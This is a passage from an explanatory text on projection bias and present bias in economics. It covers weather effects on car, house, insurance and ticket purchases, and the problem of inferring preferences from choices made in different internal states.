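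That percentage is relative to the usual return rate. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* reports that the cold increases the return rate by 0.57 percentage points, or about six extra returns per thousand items sold. Together, the two figures imply that buyers normally return about 14% of these items.

Many people keep things they regret buying, so the bias could be large even if returns change only a little. To estimate the bias itself, Conlin and colleagues used a structural model, a set of equations describing how buyers decide. The model includes the projection bias formula, and from the data they estimated a, the weight on current tastes, at about 0.5.

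Suppose a coat costs $100 and will be worth $90 to a buyer over the winter. She is shopping on a bitterly cold day, and if every day were that cold, the coat would be worth $130 to her. With a = 0.5, it seems worth $110, so she orders it. With a = 0.2, it seems worth $98, so she does not. The coat arrives in a mild week, and if every day were that mild, it would be worth only $70. With a = 0.5, it now seems worth $80, and she returns it if doing so costs her less than $20.

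An analyst doesn't observe the $130, the $70 or the cost of returning the coat. A strong bias and a weak effect of temperature on the coat's value could produce the same returns as a weak bias and a strong effect, so the estimate of *a* depends on how the model separates the two. It also depends on the assumption that buyers forecast the weather correctly, since a cold snap that made them expect a harsh winter would also lead to more returns.

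The weather can also affect the decision to return a coat. If the coat were really worth $104 to the buyer, she would be right to order it, but in a mild week it would seem worth only $87 and she might send it back by mistake.

### Convertibles and four-wheel drives

Cars are a stricter test because they cost more and last longer. In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Meghan Busse, Devin Pope and colleagues analysed every new or used car sale between 2001 and 2008 at about a fifth of America's new-car dealerships.

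Convertibles usually sell best in April. This is not evidence of bias, because someone who buys in April has the whole summer ahead of her. Busse and colleagues therefore compared each week with the same week of other years in the same area, after adjusting for differences between years. An unusually warm week in November should not make a convertible much more useful, since winter is about to begin. These are their main estimates:

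| Type of vehicle | Weather that week | Change in share of sales (percentage points) | Usual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convertible** | 20°F warmer than usual | +0.22 | 2.6% |
| **Convertible** | Clear instead of overcast | +0.17 | 2.6% |
| **Four-wheel drive** | 20°F colder than usual | +1.0 | 33.5% |
| **Four-wheel drive** | About 10 inches of snow | +1.0 | 33.5% |
| **Black** | 20°F warmer than usual | −0.26 | 12.6% |
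| **Black** | Clear instead of overcast | −0.71 | 12.6% |

Black cars are included because they get uncomfortably hot in the sun. For convertibles, the effect of temperature was about as clear from October through December as in spring. It was absent in Miami and generally disappeared where the usual daily high for the week was above 80 to 85°F. Busse and colleagues argue that projection bias predicts this, because extra warmth does not make driving with the roof down more pleasant when the day is already hot.

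The figures for four-wheel drives are harder to interpret. After a snowstorm, dealers sold fewer four-wheel drives than usual, but sales of other vehicles fell more, so four-wheel drives made up a larger share of sales. Part of that increase reflects which customers were willing to visit a dealership in the snow.

Warm weather has a modest effect on convertible purchases. In a week 20°F warmer than usual, about two more buyers in every thousand choose a convertible. This is a change of about 0.08 in log-odds, roughly a tenth of the effect that hunger at the time of choosing had on snack choices in Amsterdam. The comparison is rough because 20°F of warmth and an afternoon without food are not equivalent.

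The effect looks larger in dollars. Busse and colleagues calculate that a price change of $567 to $1,133 would alter convertible sales by as much. They assume an average price of $40,000, but elsewhere they report an average of $30,845 for all the convertibles in their data, which would make the range about $440 to $870. Both ranges rely on estimates of how buyers respond to the price of a single model. Buyers probably respond less to the price of convertibles as a group, because they can't avoid a general increase by choosing a different convertible. The true figures could therefore be higher.

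### Other explanations for the car sales

A buyer who has already decided on a convertible might wait for a sunny day to buy it. If the weather affected only the timing of purchases, a warm week would reduce sales in the weeks that followed. Busse and colleagues found no such drop over the next twelve weeks, so timing does not appear to explain the effect of warmth on convertible sales. For four-wheel drives, they found that lower sales in later weeks cancelled out about 47% of the increase associated with snow, so timing explains that part of the effect.

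Weather also affects clothing sales. Roth Tran (2022) studied daily sales at the stores of an American clothing and sporting goods brand, and found that the effects of weather remained after accounting for purchases that shifted to other times, other stores or the brand's website. This does not show that the customers made mistakes, since someone who buys a raincoat in the rain may have needed one for years.

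Learning could also explain the effect of weather on convertible sales if customers need good weather for a test drive. Someone whose car breaks down in January might buy a hardtop because it is too cold to try a convertible with the roof down. This would not produce a later drop in sales, so the analysis of timing cannot rule it out. But people can test a convertible comfortably under cloud, and cloud still reduced sales after Busse and colleagues accounted for temperature and rain. Extra warmth also increased sales when the usual high was between 60 and 80°F, which is already warm enough for a test drive.

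People who already own a convertible have even less to learn. Among customers trading one in, about 25% bought another, and a week 20°F warmer than usual raised this share by 1.2 percentage points. That is a relative increase of about 5%, compared with 8.5% for all buyers. Experience may therefore reduce the error without removing it, though the estimate is less precise than the one for all buyers because far fewer people trade in a convertible.

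Present bias would make buyers give too much weight to the first sunny drive, but one week is a tiny part of the time Americans own a car, which averages just over five years. Someone who gave immediate pleasure twice the weight of later pleasure would still have to value the extra enjoyment of one warm week at about $280 to $570 to match the study's price calculation, even though she could rent a convertible for that week instead.

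Good weather might also put people in the mood to spend more on anything, and convertibles are expensive. Busse and colleagues tested this by looking at other expensive vehicles. Warm weather did not measurably increase the share of vehicles sold for more than $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. A general willingness to spend is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but mood could still have a more specific effect, such as making outdoor fun more appealing.

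Dealers may add to the effect by moving convertibles to the front of the lot if they expect warm weather to sell them. The estimates combine the reactions of buyers and dealers, so they don't directly measure buyers' forecasting errors.

The evidence of regret is weaker for cars than for coats, because a buyer can't mail a car back and a new car loses value once it leaves the dealership. Busse and colleagues could see a resale only if it took place at a dealership in their sample, so they missed most resales. A convertible bought in a week 20°F warmer than usual was 0.34 percentage points more likely to reappear in their data within two years, compared with a usual rate of about 7.3%. The one-year and three-year results were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The evidence was more consistent for four-wheel drives bought in unusually cold weeks.

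The weather had little effect on vehicle prices. Unusual warmth had no clear effect on the prices of new convertibles, and temperatures 20°F warmer than usual raised the average price of used ones by about $80. For four-wheel drives, most of the price changes were small and in the opposite direction from the one expected. An analyst who looked only at prices could therefore conclude that the weather did not affect demand.

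### Houses with swimming pools

In the same paper, Busse and colleagues studied more than four million houses that sold at least twice between 1998 and 2008. They compared each house's sale prices, after adjusting for price changes in its county. A house with a pool sold for about 0.4% more if the buyer agreed to the purchase in summer rather than winter. These houses sold for $398,000 on average, so the difference is about $1,600.

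The delay between signing a contract and moving in makes this result hard to explain as a sensible response to the season. Pools added an especially large amount to the price when buyers signed in August, even though they typically would not move in until October. Present bias can't easily explain this either, because buyers could not swim in the pool on the day they agreed to buy the house.

The records contain only the date on which each sale was completed. Busse and colleagues assumed, from a small set of sales around Chicago, that buyers had signed two months earlier. The weather when people decided is therefore uncertain, but many of those who paid more for a pool still took possession after the summer.

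People who shop for houses in summer may differ from those who shop at other times of year. Families with children, for example, may prefer to move between school years and may also care more about pools. Comparing different sales of the same house does not remove this problem, because the buyers are different each time. But such families would presumably also pay more for extra bedrooms, and Busse and colleagues found no meaningful seasonal pattern in the value of bedrooms, bathrooms or floor space.

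They found a smaller seasonal pattern for central air conditioning and none for fireplaces or plot size. They suggest the last two may show no pattern because people enjoy a fireplace from autumn to spring and a large garden for most of the year. That is plausible, but higher winter prices for fireplaces would have counted as evidence of projection bias, so their absence should count at least a little against it.

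### Projection bias or salience

Busse and colleagues published a later version of the car study in 2015 under a more cautious title, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. They still argued that weather affects purchases in ways standard economics can't explain, but treated projection bias and salience as the two main psychological explanations.

Salience is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out. On a sunny day, a buyer may think more about a convertible's folding roof and less about its small boot. She could correctly predict how much she will enjoy each feature and still choose badly because the roof is on her mind. Under projection bias, she considers both features but overestimates how much she will enjoy driving with the roof down in February. Either error leads her to buy the convertible and regret it when the weather changes.

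The sales data only weakly distinguish them. If warm weather stands out mainly by contrast with recent weeks, it should raise sales less after a warm month. The estimates for convertibles point slightly the other way, with previous warm weeks more often adding to current sales than reducing them, although most of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero. This counts against that version of salience, but the weather might also stand out because it is unusual for the season or because the sun is shining.

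The distinction matters for a system that learns from purchases. If the problem is salience, showing the buyer all of a car's features side by side could help. But if she misjudges her future tastes, she could study a complete list and still make the same mistake.

In *Sunspots That Matter* (2023), Stefan Lamp found that households also adopt more solar panels after unusually sunny weather. He considered both projection bias and salience likely causes. Because sunshine may remind people that solar panels exist, this result is even weaker evidence about changes in taste than the convertible study.

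### Health insurance and air pollution

Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the Air*, found that people bought 7.2% more health insurance contracts on a day when air pollution was one standard deviation higher. They also found evidence of regret. Buyers could cancel free of charge during a cooling-off period, and were 4.0% more likely to do so if pollution during that period was one standard deviation lower than on the day of purchase.

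One day of pollution makes little difference to how much medical care a person will need over the life of an insurance contract. Present bias does not naturally explain the purchases, because insurance provides no immediate pleasure on a smoggy day. Some buyers may have already planned to get insurance and bought it when the smog reminded them, but they would have no reason to cancel when the air cleared.

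Information is a more serious alternative explanation for why pollution raises insurance purchases. *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a study of supplemental medical insurance in nearly 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016. The researchers concluded that news coverage of heavy pollution reminded households of a real need, so the additional purchases were not necessarily excessive. Chen, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also emphasise information in *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, finding that pollution raises purchases once pollution data are public.

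This explanation fits the purchases better than the cancellations, since a household that has learned a lasting fact about its health risks should not change its mind because of a few clear days. Chang and colleagues considered several mechanisms and found most support for projection bias and salience. But the cancellations do not prove that people were wrong to buy the insurance, because clean air may have made them underestimate a need they had judged correctly in the smog.

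Buying health insurance also differs from buying a burger because it depends on how likely a person thinks she is to fall ill. Smog may change that belief without changing how much she wants treatment if she does fall ill. If so, a model that allowed only her tastes to vary would wrongly attribute the error to her tastes instead of her beliefs.

### Tickets and college places

Purchases for a fixed date avoid some of these problems. In *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets*, Buchheim and Kolaska (2017) found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected customers' decisions to buy advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, even though it does not affect the experience of watching a film on another day and customers can check a reliable forecast.

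Present bias can't explain this, because customers don't see the film when they buy the ticket. They also don't need to try the product first, as they might with a car. Buchheim and Kolaska concluded that the rational explanations they considered could not fully explain the results either. The remaining candidates were projection bias, salience and the mistaken belief that today's weather will continue. The last is an error about the environment state, and a customer who makes it may still know exactly how much she would enjoy a film in the rain.

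Uri Simonsohn's *Weather to Go to College* (2010) examined the enrolment decisions of 1,284 prospective students who had visited a university known for academic work rather than recreation. Students were about 9 percentage points more likely to enrol when cloud cover during their visit was one standard deviation greater. Simonsohn also used a survey to show that clouds make academic activities more appealing.

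That is a surprisingly large effect for a decision that students have months to consider, and the sample is far smaller than the car study's. Small samples tend to exaggerate the effects that reach statistical significance. The result is also hard to attribute entirely to a forecast made on a cloudy day, because students usually decide later, in different weather. They may have misremembered the visit as better than it would have been in the sun.

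### Tastes that change with habit or from month to month

Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) paid students to go to the gym and asked them to predict how often they would go after the payments stopped. When the payments ended, the students went more often than they had before the experiment, which Acland and Levy interpreted as a new habit. The students did not appear to have predicted this increase, which is what one would expect if they projected their current lack of a habit onto the future.

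The students also greatly overestimated how often they would go to the gym overall. Acland and Levy attributed this to present bias that the students did not foresee, which led them to expect more self-control than they had. Their explanation therefore relies on two errors with opposite effects on predicted attendance, overestimating self-control and underestimating the effect of habit. Separating these errors depends on comparing students who received the payments with those who did not. März published a comment on the study in 2019, and it is safer to treat the results as suggestive than to use them to estimate the size of projection bias.

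*Cellular Service Demand* infers from mobile-phone customers' choice of plan how much they expected to call, then compares this with their actual use. Customers underestimated how much their desire to make calls would vary from month to month, which the paper classifies as projection bias. They also underestimated their average use and were too confident in their estimates of it. Together, these errors cost the average customer $49 a year. This figure does not separate out the cost of projection bias. The customers were also not asked what they expected, so their expectations are estimates from the model.

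These customers made their mistakes even though they could have learned from earlier bills. The paper also reports that they gave little attention to their past use, which may help explain why the mistakes persisted.

### When a past state distorts a memory

Passing conditions can sway people's survey answers as well as their purchases. *Recency and projection biases in air quality valuation by Chinese residents* (2019) used surveys of life satisfaction to estimate how much people valued cleaner air. The estimate was twice as large when it was based on pollution on the day of the survey instead of the average for the year. This suggests that people gave too much weight to current conditions when they answered, although the two estimates may also differ because cities with high average pollution differ from other cities in many ways.

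Conditions during an earlier experience can have a similar effect. Attribution bias is the tendency to attribute to a thing some of the pleasure or displeasure that came from one's state when experiencing it. Someone who tries a new restaurant when she is very hungry may remember the food as better than it was.

The projection bias formula can describe this error with one change. Let s₀ be the person's internal state when she had the experience, and s the state for which she is now judging it. Her estimate is

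(1 − g)·u(c,s) + g·u(c,s₀)

where g is the weight that her earlier state receives. Suppose Schilbach's burger buyer first ate at a certain diner when she was hungry. She is now full and deciding whether to order a burger for a time when she will also be full. With g = 0.4, the $5 that a burger was worth to her on that first visit raises her estimate to $2.60, although it will be worth only $1.

She is not hungry when she decides and will not be hungry when she eats, so recording her hunger at both times would not reveal the problem. The analyst would also need to know how hungry she was on her first visit. For the same reason, asking for someone's opinion when she is calm and fed does not guarantee an undistorted answer.

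In an experiment reported in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* (2019), Kareem Haggag, Devin Pope and colleagues randomly varied how thirsty people were before tasting an unfamiliar drink. Those who had been thirstier wanted the drink more later, even though their thirst had been temporary. This is stronger evidence about internal states than the weather studies provide, because the researchers changed the state directly.

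They also used data on thousands of visitors to an amusement park. Visitors who had pleasant weather on their last trip were more likely to say they would return, and more likely to do so. Learning could instead explain this result, since a first-time visitor might reasonably infer something about the local climate from that day's weather. Learning is a less convincing explanation for the drink result, because a person knows whether she was thirsty and should be able to allow for it.

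A similar error may affect what people choose to study. In 2021, Haggag and other colleagues examined this at the United States Military Academy, which assigns class times effectively at random. Students who took a required course at 7:30 in the morning were about 10% less likely to choose that subject as their major than those who took it later in the day. Having other classes immediately beforehand had a similar effect, which suggests that tiredness was responsible.

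The students may have blamed the subject for how tired they felt. Alternatively, tired students may have learned less, which would give them a good reason to choose a different major. Haggag and colleagues argue that attribution bias fits the overall pattern better than the competing explanations. If they are right, a student could choose her major when fully rested and still be influenced by how tired she was in class months earlier.

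## What economists can and cannot identify from state-dependent choices

Hunger experiments and sales records for convertibles show that passing conditions affect choices. To infer preferences from such choices, an analyst also has to work out how much a person wants something in each internal state, and whether she allowed correctly for changes in state when she planned ahead. Choices alone usually don't contain enough information for this, but economists have proved several results about when they do.

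### Probability and utility

Suppose the office worker thinks there is a 40% chance she will be hungry at lunch next Tuesday. If she is hungry, a burger will be worth 5 points more to her than a salad, and if she is full, it will be worth 2 points less. Weighting each case by its probability gives the burger an expected advantage of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, so she orders it.

We can halve the probability of hunger and double what is at stake when she is hungry. She then puts the chance of hunger at 20%, and a burger will be worth 10 points more than a salad if she is hungry. The probability that she will be full rises by a third, to 80%, so we reduce the salad's advantage by a quarter, to 1.5 points. The burger's expected advantage is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.8 points, as before. If we rescale the value of every dish in the same way, she will place the same order from any menu, even if the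 caterer lets her order one dish in case she is hungry and another in case she is full.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general rule. Let π(s) be the probability that she assigns to internal state s, and pick any positive number k(s) for each s. Then replace her utilities and probabilities by

u′(c,s) = u(c,s)/k(s)

π′(s) = π(s)k(s) / Σ π(t)k(t)

The sum runs over all internal states t. In the example, k is 1/2 for hunger and 4/3 for fullness. Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, and the rule multiplies every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change her choices.

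The rule holds for any uncertain event, and the economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni studied it as a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from bets. Baccelli illustrates it with a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. The surgeon thinks each outcome is equally likely, but he would enjoy money half as much if she died, so he bets as if she had a two-thirds chance of surviving. If her death would make him stop caring about money altogether, he would bet as if she were certain to survive. If his wife used his bets to decide whether to have the operation, she would overestimate her chance of survival.

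Some kinds of state-dependent utility can be detected from choices. If the surgeon would become more cautious with money after his wife's death, his bets would imply different probabilities at different stakes, and an analyst could notice the contradiction. A caterer who sees what the office worker orders when hungry and when full can learn which dish she prefers in each condition. But the caterer cannot tell from those orders whether her preference for burgers when hungry is stronger than her preference for salads when full. A diary of how often she is hungry would supply the missing probability only if her own estimate of it were accurate.

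Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people to rank imaginary lotteries as well. The office worker might be asked to compare two lotteries, one of which gives her a 30% chance of being hungry with a burger and a 70% chance of being full with a salad. Because she is told the probabilities, her answers reveal her utilities, and her real choices then reveal her beliefs. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result. The method requires her imaginary and real preferences to agree within each internal state. It also requires her to imagine conditions she isn't in, which projection bias makes difficult. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some similar way.

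### How a consistent person can appear to give in

The freedom to rescale utilities also weakens a popular test for present bias, in which people choose in advance and can later change their minds. Read and van Leeuwen's participants in Amsterdam chose a healthy snack about 50% of the time a week ahead, but only about 20% when they unexpectedly got to choose again on the day. Economists often cite this as an example of people planning to eat healthily and then giving in to temptation.

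Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that unbiased people could have produced these figures. Suppose that on 20% of days a person feels overfull and values the unhealthy snack 5 points less than fruit. On the other 80% of days, she values it 1 point more. The snack's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so she should order fruit if she has to choose before she knows how she will feel. When the day comes, she will want the snack four times out of five. Ordering fruit was still correct, because it protected her against the one day in five when the snack would have revolted her.

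To match the 50%, Strack and Taubinsky assume that 62% of people already know a week ahead how they will feel. The 38% who don't know all order fruit, and so do a fifth of those who know, which makes about half of everybody. On the day, 20% want fruit. About 30% of people switch from fruit to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky put the share who switch at 38%, but a fifth of those people feel gorged on the day and keep their fruit.)

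Most people probably don't know a week ahead whether they will feel gorged, but the example only has to show that the data cannot rule out consistent planning. Strack and Taubinsky prove that this holds far more generally. They call a person time-consistent if her later choices are best for her in each internal state and her advance choice is best on average, given the correct probabilities of those states. Their main theorem applies when the options can be ordered along a line, such as different shares of a job to do today. It assumes that on any given day a person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Any choice between just two options meets this condition.

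If an analyst knows how a person ranks all the options in advance and every ranking she might have later, the theorem implies that the analyst can rule out time-consistency only if the person ranks two options one way in advance and the same two options the opposite way every time she chooses later.

Suppose she orders fruit in advance but, when the time comes, wants it over a chocolate bar on only one day in a hundred. Her choices are consistent if her preference for fruit on that day is more than 99 times as strong as her preference for chocolate on the others. Her daily choices can't rule this out, however often she picks chocolate, because they show which snack she wants but not how strongly she wants it.

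When the options have no natural order, other patterns can also rule out time-consistency, but not if each option is sometimes the person's favourite. Softmax choice models always meet this condition because they give every option some chance of coming first. Any estimate of inconsistency from such a model therefore relies on the assumed distribution of taste shocks. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind in which the choices alone rule out time-consistency.

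In most published studies, people revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately gratifying. Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and they do not conclude that people are consistent. They recommend treating such data as weak evidence of present bias, as a careful scientist treats a correlation.

The theorem also does not undermine the Amsterdam experiment's other finding, that hunger at the time of choosing affected orders for the following week. A consistent planner's current hunger should not affect what she orders for next week unless it helps her predict how hungry she will be then.

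### One set of choices, many estimates of present bias

To measure how strong present bias is, researchers usually estimate a parameter, here called b, which is the weight a person gives to later costs relative to immediate ones. (Many papers call it β, the symbol used above for the ordinary discount factor.) If b is 1, she has no present bias. If it is 0.8, she counts tomorrow's effort as 80% as unpleasant as the same effort today. A value above 1 means she gives extra weight to the future.

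Strack and Taubinsky imagine a person who has to divide a job between two days. In advance, she plans to do half on each. When the first day arrives, she can change the plan, and over many repetitions she does an average of 45% that day, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. This looks like mild present bias. But the work may be more unpleasant on some days than on others, and the estimate of b depends on what she learns about this before she revises her plan. All the estimates below fit the same choices exactly:

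| What she learns before revising the plan | b if unpleasantness rises with the square of effort | b if it rises with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| **How unpleasant both days will be, with no link between them** | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| **Only how unpleasant the first day is, with no link to the second** | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| **How unpleasant the second day will be, having already known about the first** | 0.93 | 1.11 |
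| **Only the first day, with weaker effects on the second** | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| **Only the first day, with amplified effects on the second** | 1.53 | 8.17 |

The estimates differ because, in the model, a few days are terrible and most are slightly better than average. If she learns only about the first day, it usually turns out easier than she expected, so a consistent person would usually do more than half the work then. Doing only 45% is a sign of strong present bias. If she learns about the second day instead, that day usually looks easier than expected, which gives her a good reason to postpone work, so doing 45% on the first day implies little or no bias.

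Such studies have typically used the assumptions in the first row. Strack and Taubinsky see no reason to prefer these assumptions, and the resulting estimates fall between the lowest and highest that the data allow.

The extreme values of 0.15 and 8.17 are less worrying because the model produces them only if a day one standard deviation worse than a typical one makes the work about seven times as unpleasant. But the range is still wide for real data. Strack and Taubinsky reanalysed a 2015 experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger. Even after dropping the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates, they found that the data were consistent with any average b between 0.66 and 1.12, a range that includes both strong present bias and none.

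An analyst could avoid the problem by assuming that tastes don't fluctuate and that people who revise their plans more are more present-biased. In that case, the same people should make similar revisions every time. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger tested this by having people choose food on two occasions, and found that how far people switched towards less healthy food on one occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with how far they switched on the other. Strack and Taubinsky square these figures and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation. That is probably too low, because if each revision reflects a stable trait plus independent noise, the trait's share of the variation equals the correlation, or 20% to 33%. On either calculation, most of the variation comes from something other than stable differences in present bias.

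### Tiredness that looks like impatience

In Strack and Taubinsky's examples, people forecast correctly, but their tastes change. Zhang (2021) shows in *Times Are Changing* that forecasting errors can also distort estimates of how much people care about the future.

Suppose a health check will be worth 100 to a person next year if she is ill and 20 if she is healthy, with equal chances of each, so its expected value is 60. If she is healthy now and projection bias gives her current tastes a weight of 0.5, she expects the check to be worth only 60 if she falls ill. She therefore values it at 40, the average of 60 and 20. An analyst who doesn't know about projection bias would conclude that she discounts next year by a third. If she were ill now, she would value the check at 80, as if next year mattered more to her than this one. Zhang proves that a discount factor alone can reproduce any choice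 that projection bias causes in a single internal state, so data from only one state cannot distinguish projection bias from discounting.

Zhang tested how much this matters in an online experiment with 430 people, who took part in two sessions two days apart. In each session, they had to complete ten tedious tasks, which involved counting the zeros in a large grid of ones and zeros. In the first session, they also stated the lowest payment they would accept for one extra task, either at the end of that session or at the end of the next. They would receive the money at the same time in either case. Zhang randomly asked some people after one task, when they were fresh, and others after nine, when they were tired. Everyone would get a two-minute rest before any extra task. These were the average payments they asked for:

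| | Extra task later that day | Extra task two days later |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked when fresh** | 34p | 34p |
| **Asked when tired** | 44p | 38p |

Tiredness affected the answers more than the delay did. The effect was clear for work on the same day but less certain for work two days later (p = 0.08, one-sided test).

An analyst can estimate a discount factor by dividing the payment for later work by the payment for same-day work. Dividing the fresh group's 34p by the tired group's 44p gives 0.77, which implies people care much less about work two days away. Dividing the tired group's 38p by the fresh group's 34p gives about 1.11, which implies they care more about it. The second estimate is 44% higher than the first, though the delay is the same.

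Zhang calls this an upper bound because it requires the analyst to mix answers from people in different internal states. The discount factor is about 0.98 within the fresh group and about 0.87 within the tired group, a difference of 13%. But an analyst who compares people's plans with their revisions may mix answers in this way, since people often plan their work when rested and reconsider it when tired.

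The effect of tiredness disappeared in the second session, when Zhang again randomly assigned people to be asked early or late. By then, everyone had been both fresh and tired. Zhang concludes that the effect in the first session came mainly from people misjudging how tired they would be, and that experience corrected the error. In the first session, the tired group also predicted more tiredness during the extra task than the fresh group did, even though both groups would do the same ten tasks and have the same rest beforehand.

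A small positive effect could remain in the second session, since the tired group asked for 1.3p less than the fresh group on average, with a margin of error of about 6p either way. Experience also may not help as much with other internal states. The employees in Amsterdam made their error despite a lifetime of experience with hunger, and in Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's similar counting task, predictions about others got worse with more work. Zhang notes that the experiment was unusually simple, and that nobody can try out the future condition before making some important decisions, such as how much to save for old age.

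### Assigning internal states at random

Zhang's design avoids the identification problem by varying the internal state directly. Random assignment makes the fresh and tired groups similar on average in every other respect, so a difference in their plans for the same future task must come from what happened to them before they chose. A change in tastes on the day of the task cannot explain the difference, because both groups face the same future.

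However, the current internal state must not carry useful information about the future. Someone who has counted zeros in nine grids knows more about the task than someone who has done one. If the gap between the tired and fresh groups had arisen only because the tired group had learned how unpleasant the task was, the fresh group should have raised its demands in the second session. Instead, the gap closed mostly because the tired group asked for less.

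Random assignment shows that at least one group's prediction is wrong, but not which. To find out, researchers need to observe people when the consequences arrive. Zhang asked people how tired they were after their rest. In the first session, the fresh group had predicted less tiredness than the tired group had, and both predictions were wrong. Random assignment is also limited to internal states that researchers can safely create. They can give people tedious work or ask them to skip lunch, but they can't randomly assign depression.

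A simpler approach would be to measure how prone each person is to projection. Zhang asked participants whether they usually overestimate or underestimate their ability to adapt to life changes. Those who reported underestimating it tended to give answers that depended more on tiredness, but the relationship was clear only in the second session. This survey question needs further testing before researchers can use it to correct their estimates.

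### Pricing choices in distant money

Snack choices reveal too little because they do not show how strongly a person prefers one snack to the other. An analyst can measure the strength of that preference by asking how much money the person would give up to get the preferred snack. Strack and Taubinsky's 2026 version also concludes that time inconsistency is identifiable when people's preferences can be "priced out".

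The 2021 version illustrates this with snacks. In advance, a person would give up $1 to get fruit instead of the unhealthy snack. On the day, there is a 0.8 probability that she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead of fruit, and a 0.2 probability that she would pay $5 to get fruit instead of the unhealthy snack. On average, fruit is therefore worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to her than the unhealthy snack. A consistent person would have offered 20 cents in advance, so her $1 offer reveals an inconsistency that her choices between the snacks alone could not.

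Augenblick and Matthew Rabin applied the same idea to work by asking people how much they would do for various payments. If b is 0.8, someone who asks in advance for $8 to do an unpleasant task will ask for an average of $10 when the work is immediate. Dividing the first amount by the second gives b, even if her tastes change in between.

The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in every internal state. In the rescaling rule, this forces k(s) to be the same for all s, so it also removes the ambiguity about utility. The assumption fails if she is hungry because she has run out of money, since a dollar is then worth more to her on hungry days. Strack and Taubinsky therefore recommend small payments that arrive much later, because hunger this week should not affect how much she will value $5 next year. Work that she must do a year from now could serve the same purpose as money.

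But a person can still misjudge the value of distant money because of how she feels now. Laboratory evidence conflicts on whether hunger has this effect. The evidence on sadness is more encouraging, because sadness seemed to affect only choices that included an immediate payment.

Economists cannot tell which error caused even a clear gap between the prices people give in advance and later. If people usually plan after lunch and eat when hungry, projection bias will make them undervalue filling food in advance, and present bias can produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, economists need prices from people who plan in different internal states.

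### Choices between menus

Economists can also learn about a person's future tastes from how much she values keeping her options open. David Kreps showed in 1979 how to represent someone who prefers a larger menu because she is unsure what she will want. But his approach does not identify how likely she thinks each future taste is, because the rescaling problem applies here too. David Ahn and Todd Sarver solved this in 2013 by combining choices between menus with the choices people later make from them.

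Strack and Taubinsky's snack example combines a person's later choices with her preferences in advance. The later choices show that she wants fruit 20% of the time. In advance, she compares fruit for certain, the unhealthy snack for certain, and a free choice on the day. Free choice is worth 0.8 points more to her than fruit, because it lets her gain 1 point on 80% of days. Fruit is worth 0.2 points more than the unhealthy snack. She should therefore be indifferent between fruit for certain and a lottery that gives her free choice with probability 0.2 and the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8. An analyst who finds that she is indifferent at these odds, and already knows how often she will want fruit, can work out that she prefers fruit on those days five times as strongly as she prefers the unhealthy snack on the others.

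This method doesn't need money, but it assumes that people correctly foresee their own choices. Strack and Taubinsky object that studies usually find people only partly aware of their present bias. Projection bias causes a similar problem. Someone who expects her tastes to stay much as they are will see little reason to keep her options open, so an analyst will underestimate how much her tastes vary. The mobile-phone customers, for example, underestimated how much their desire to make calls would change.

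Researchers have also treated a willingness to give up options as evidence that people expect to give in to temptation, but it is a poor measure of present bias. A present-biased person may refuse to commit herself because she also values flexibility, and an unbiased person may accept a commitment by mistake. Strack and Taubinsky show that adding data on commitments to data on changed plans still does not identify the present-bias parameter b.

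### Exclusion restrictions

When economists have only records of what people did, and cannot assign internal states or offer menus, they look for an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects one part of the decision but not another. For example, news that margarine will cost more next month does not change how much anyone enjoys it today. If shoppers stock up, their response shows how much weight they give to the future.

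Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first show why such an assumption is necessary. They use a version of the Markov decision process with two parameters for discounting the future, the ordinary discount factor β and the present-bias parameter b. As is usual, they set the reward for one action to zero. Even then, for any values of β and b, exactly one set of rewards explains the observed behaviour perfectly, so a patient person and an impatient person with different tastes can behave identically.

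Two suitable exclusion restrictions reduce the possibilities to a finite number of pairs of β and b, each with its own set of rewards. In practice, the pairs are difficult to tell apart. A person with β = 0.9 and b = 0.8 gives next period's rewards a weight of 0.72, as does a person with β = 0.8 and b = 0.9. They differ only in how they trade off one future period against another, which has less effect on what they do now. Abbring and colleagues, who assume that people fully foresee their own present bias, find that analysts can estimate the product of β and b precisely, but not β and b individually.

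Schiraldi and Levy, in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, instead use the effects of past choices. If past choices affect what people enjoy or which options they have, as with habits, then under mild conditions the data identify both time preferences and rewards, without the analyst having to fix any reward in advance. But the analyst must observe the relevant history. Purchase records may be enough to study habits, but they seldom include when a customer last ate.

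The weather studies also use an exclusion restriction. They assume that the weather on the day of purchase has almost no effect on how much a buyer will enjoy a convertible in later years. The approach fails whenever the variable also affects how much the buyer will enjoy the purchase. For example, someone who buys an ice cream on a hot day may be responding sensibly to the heat.

### Response times

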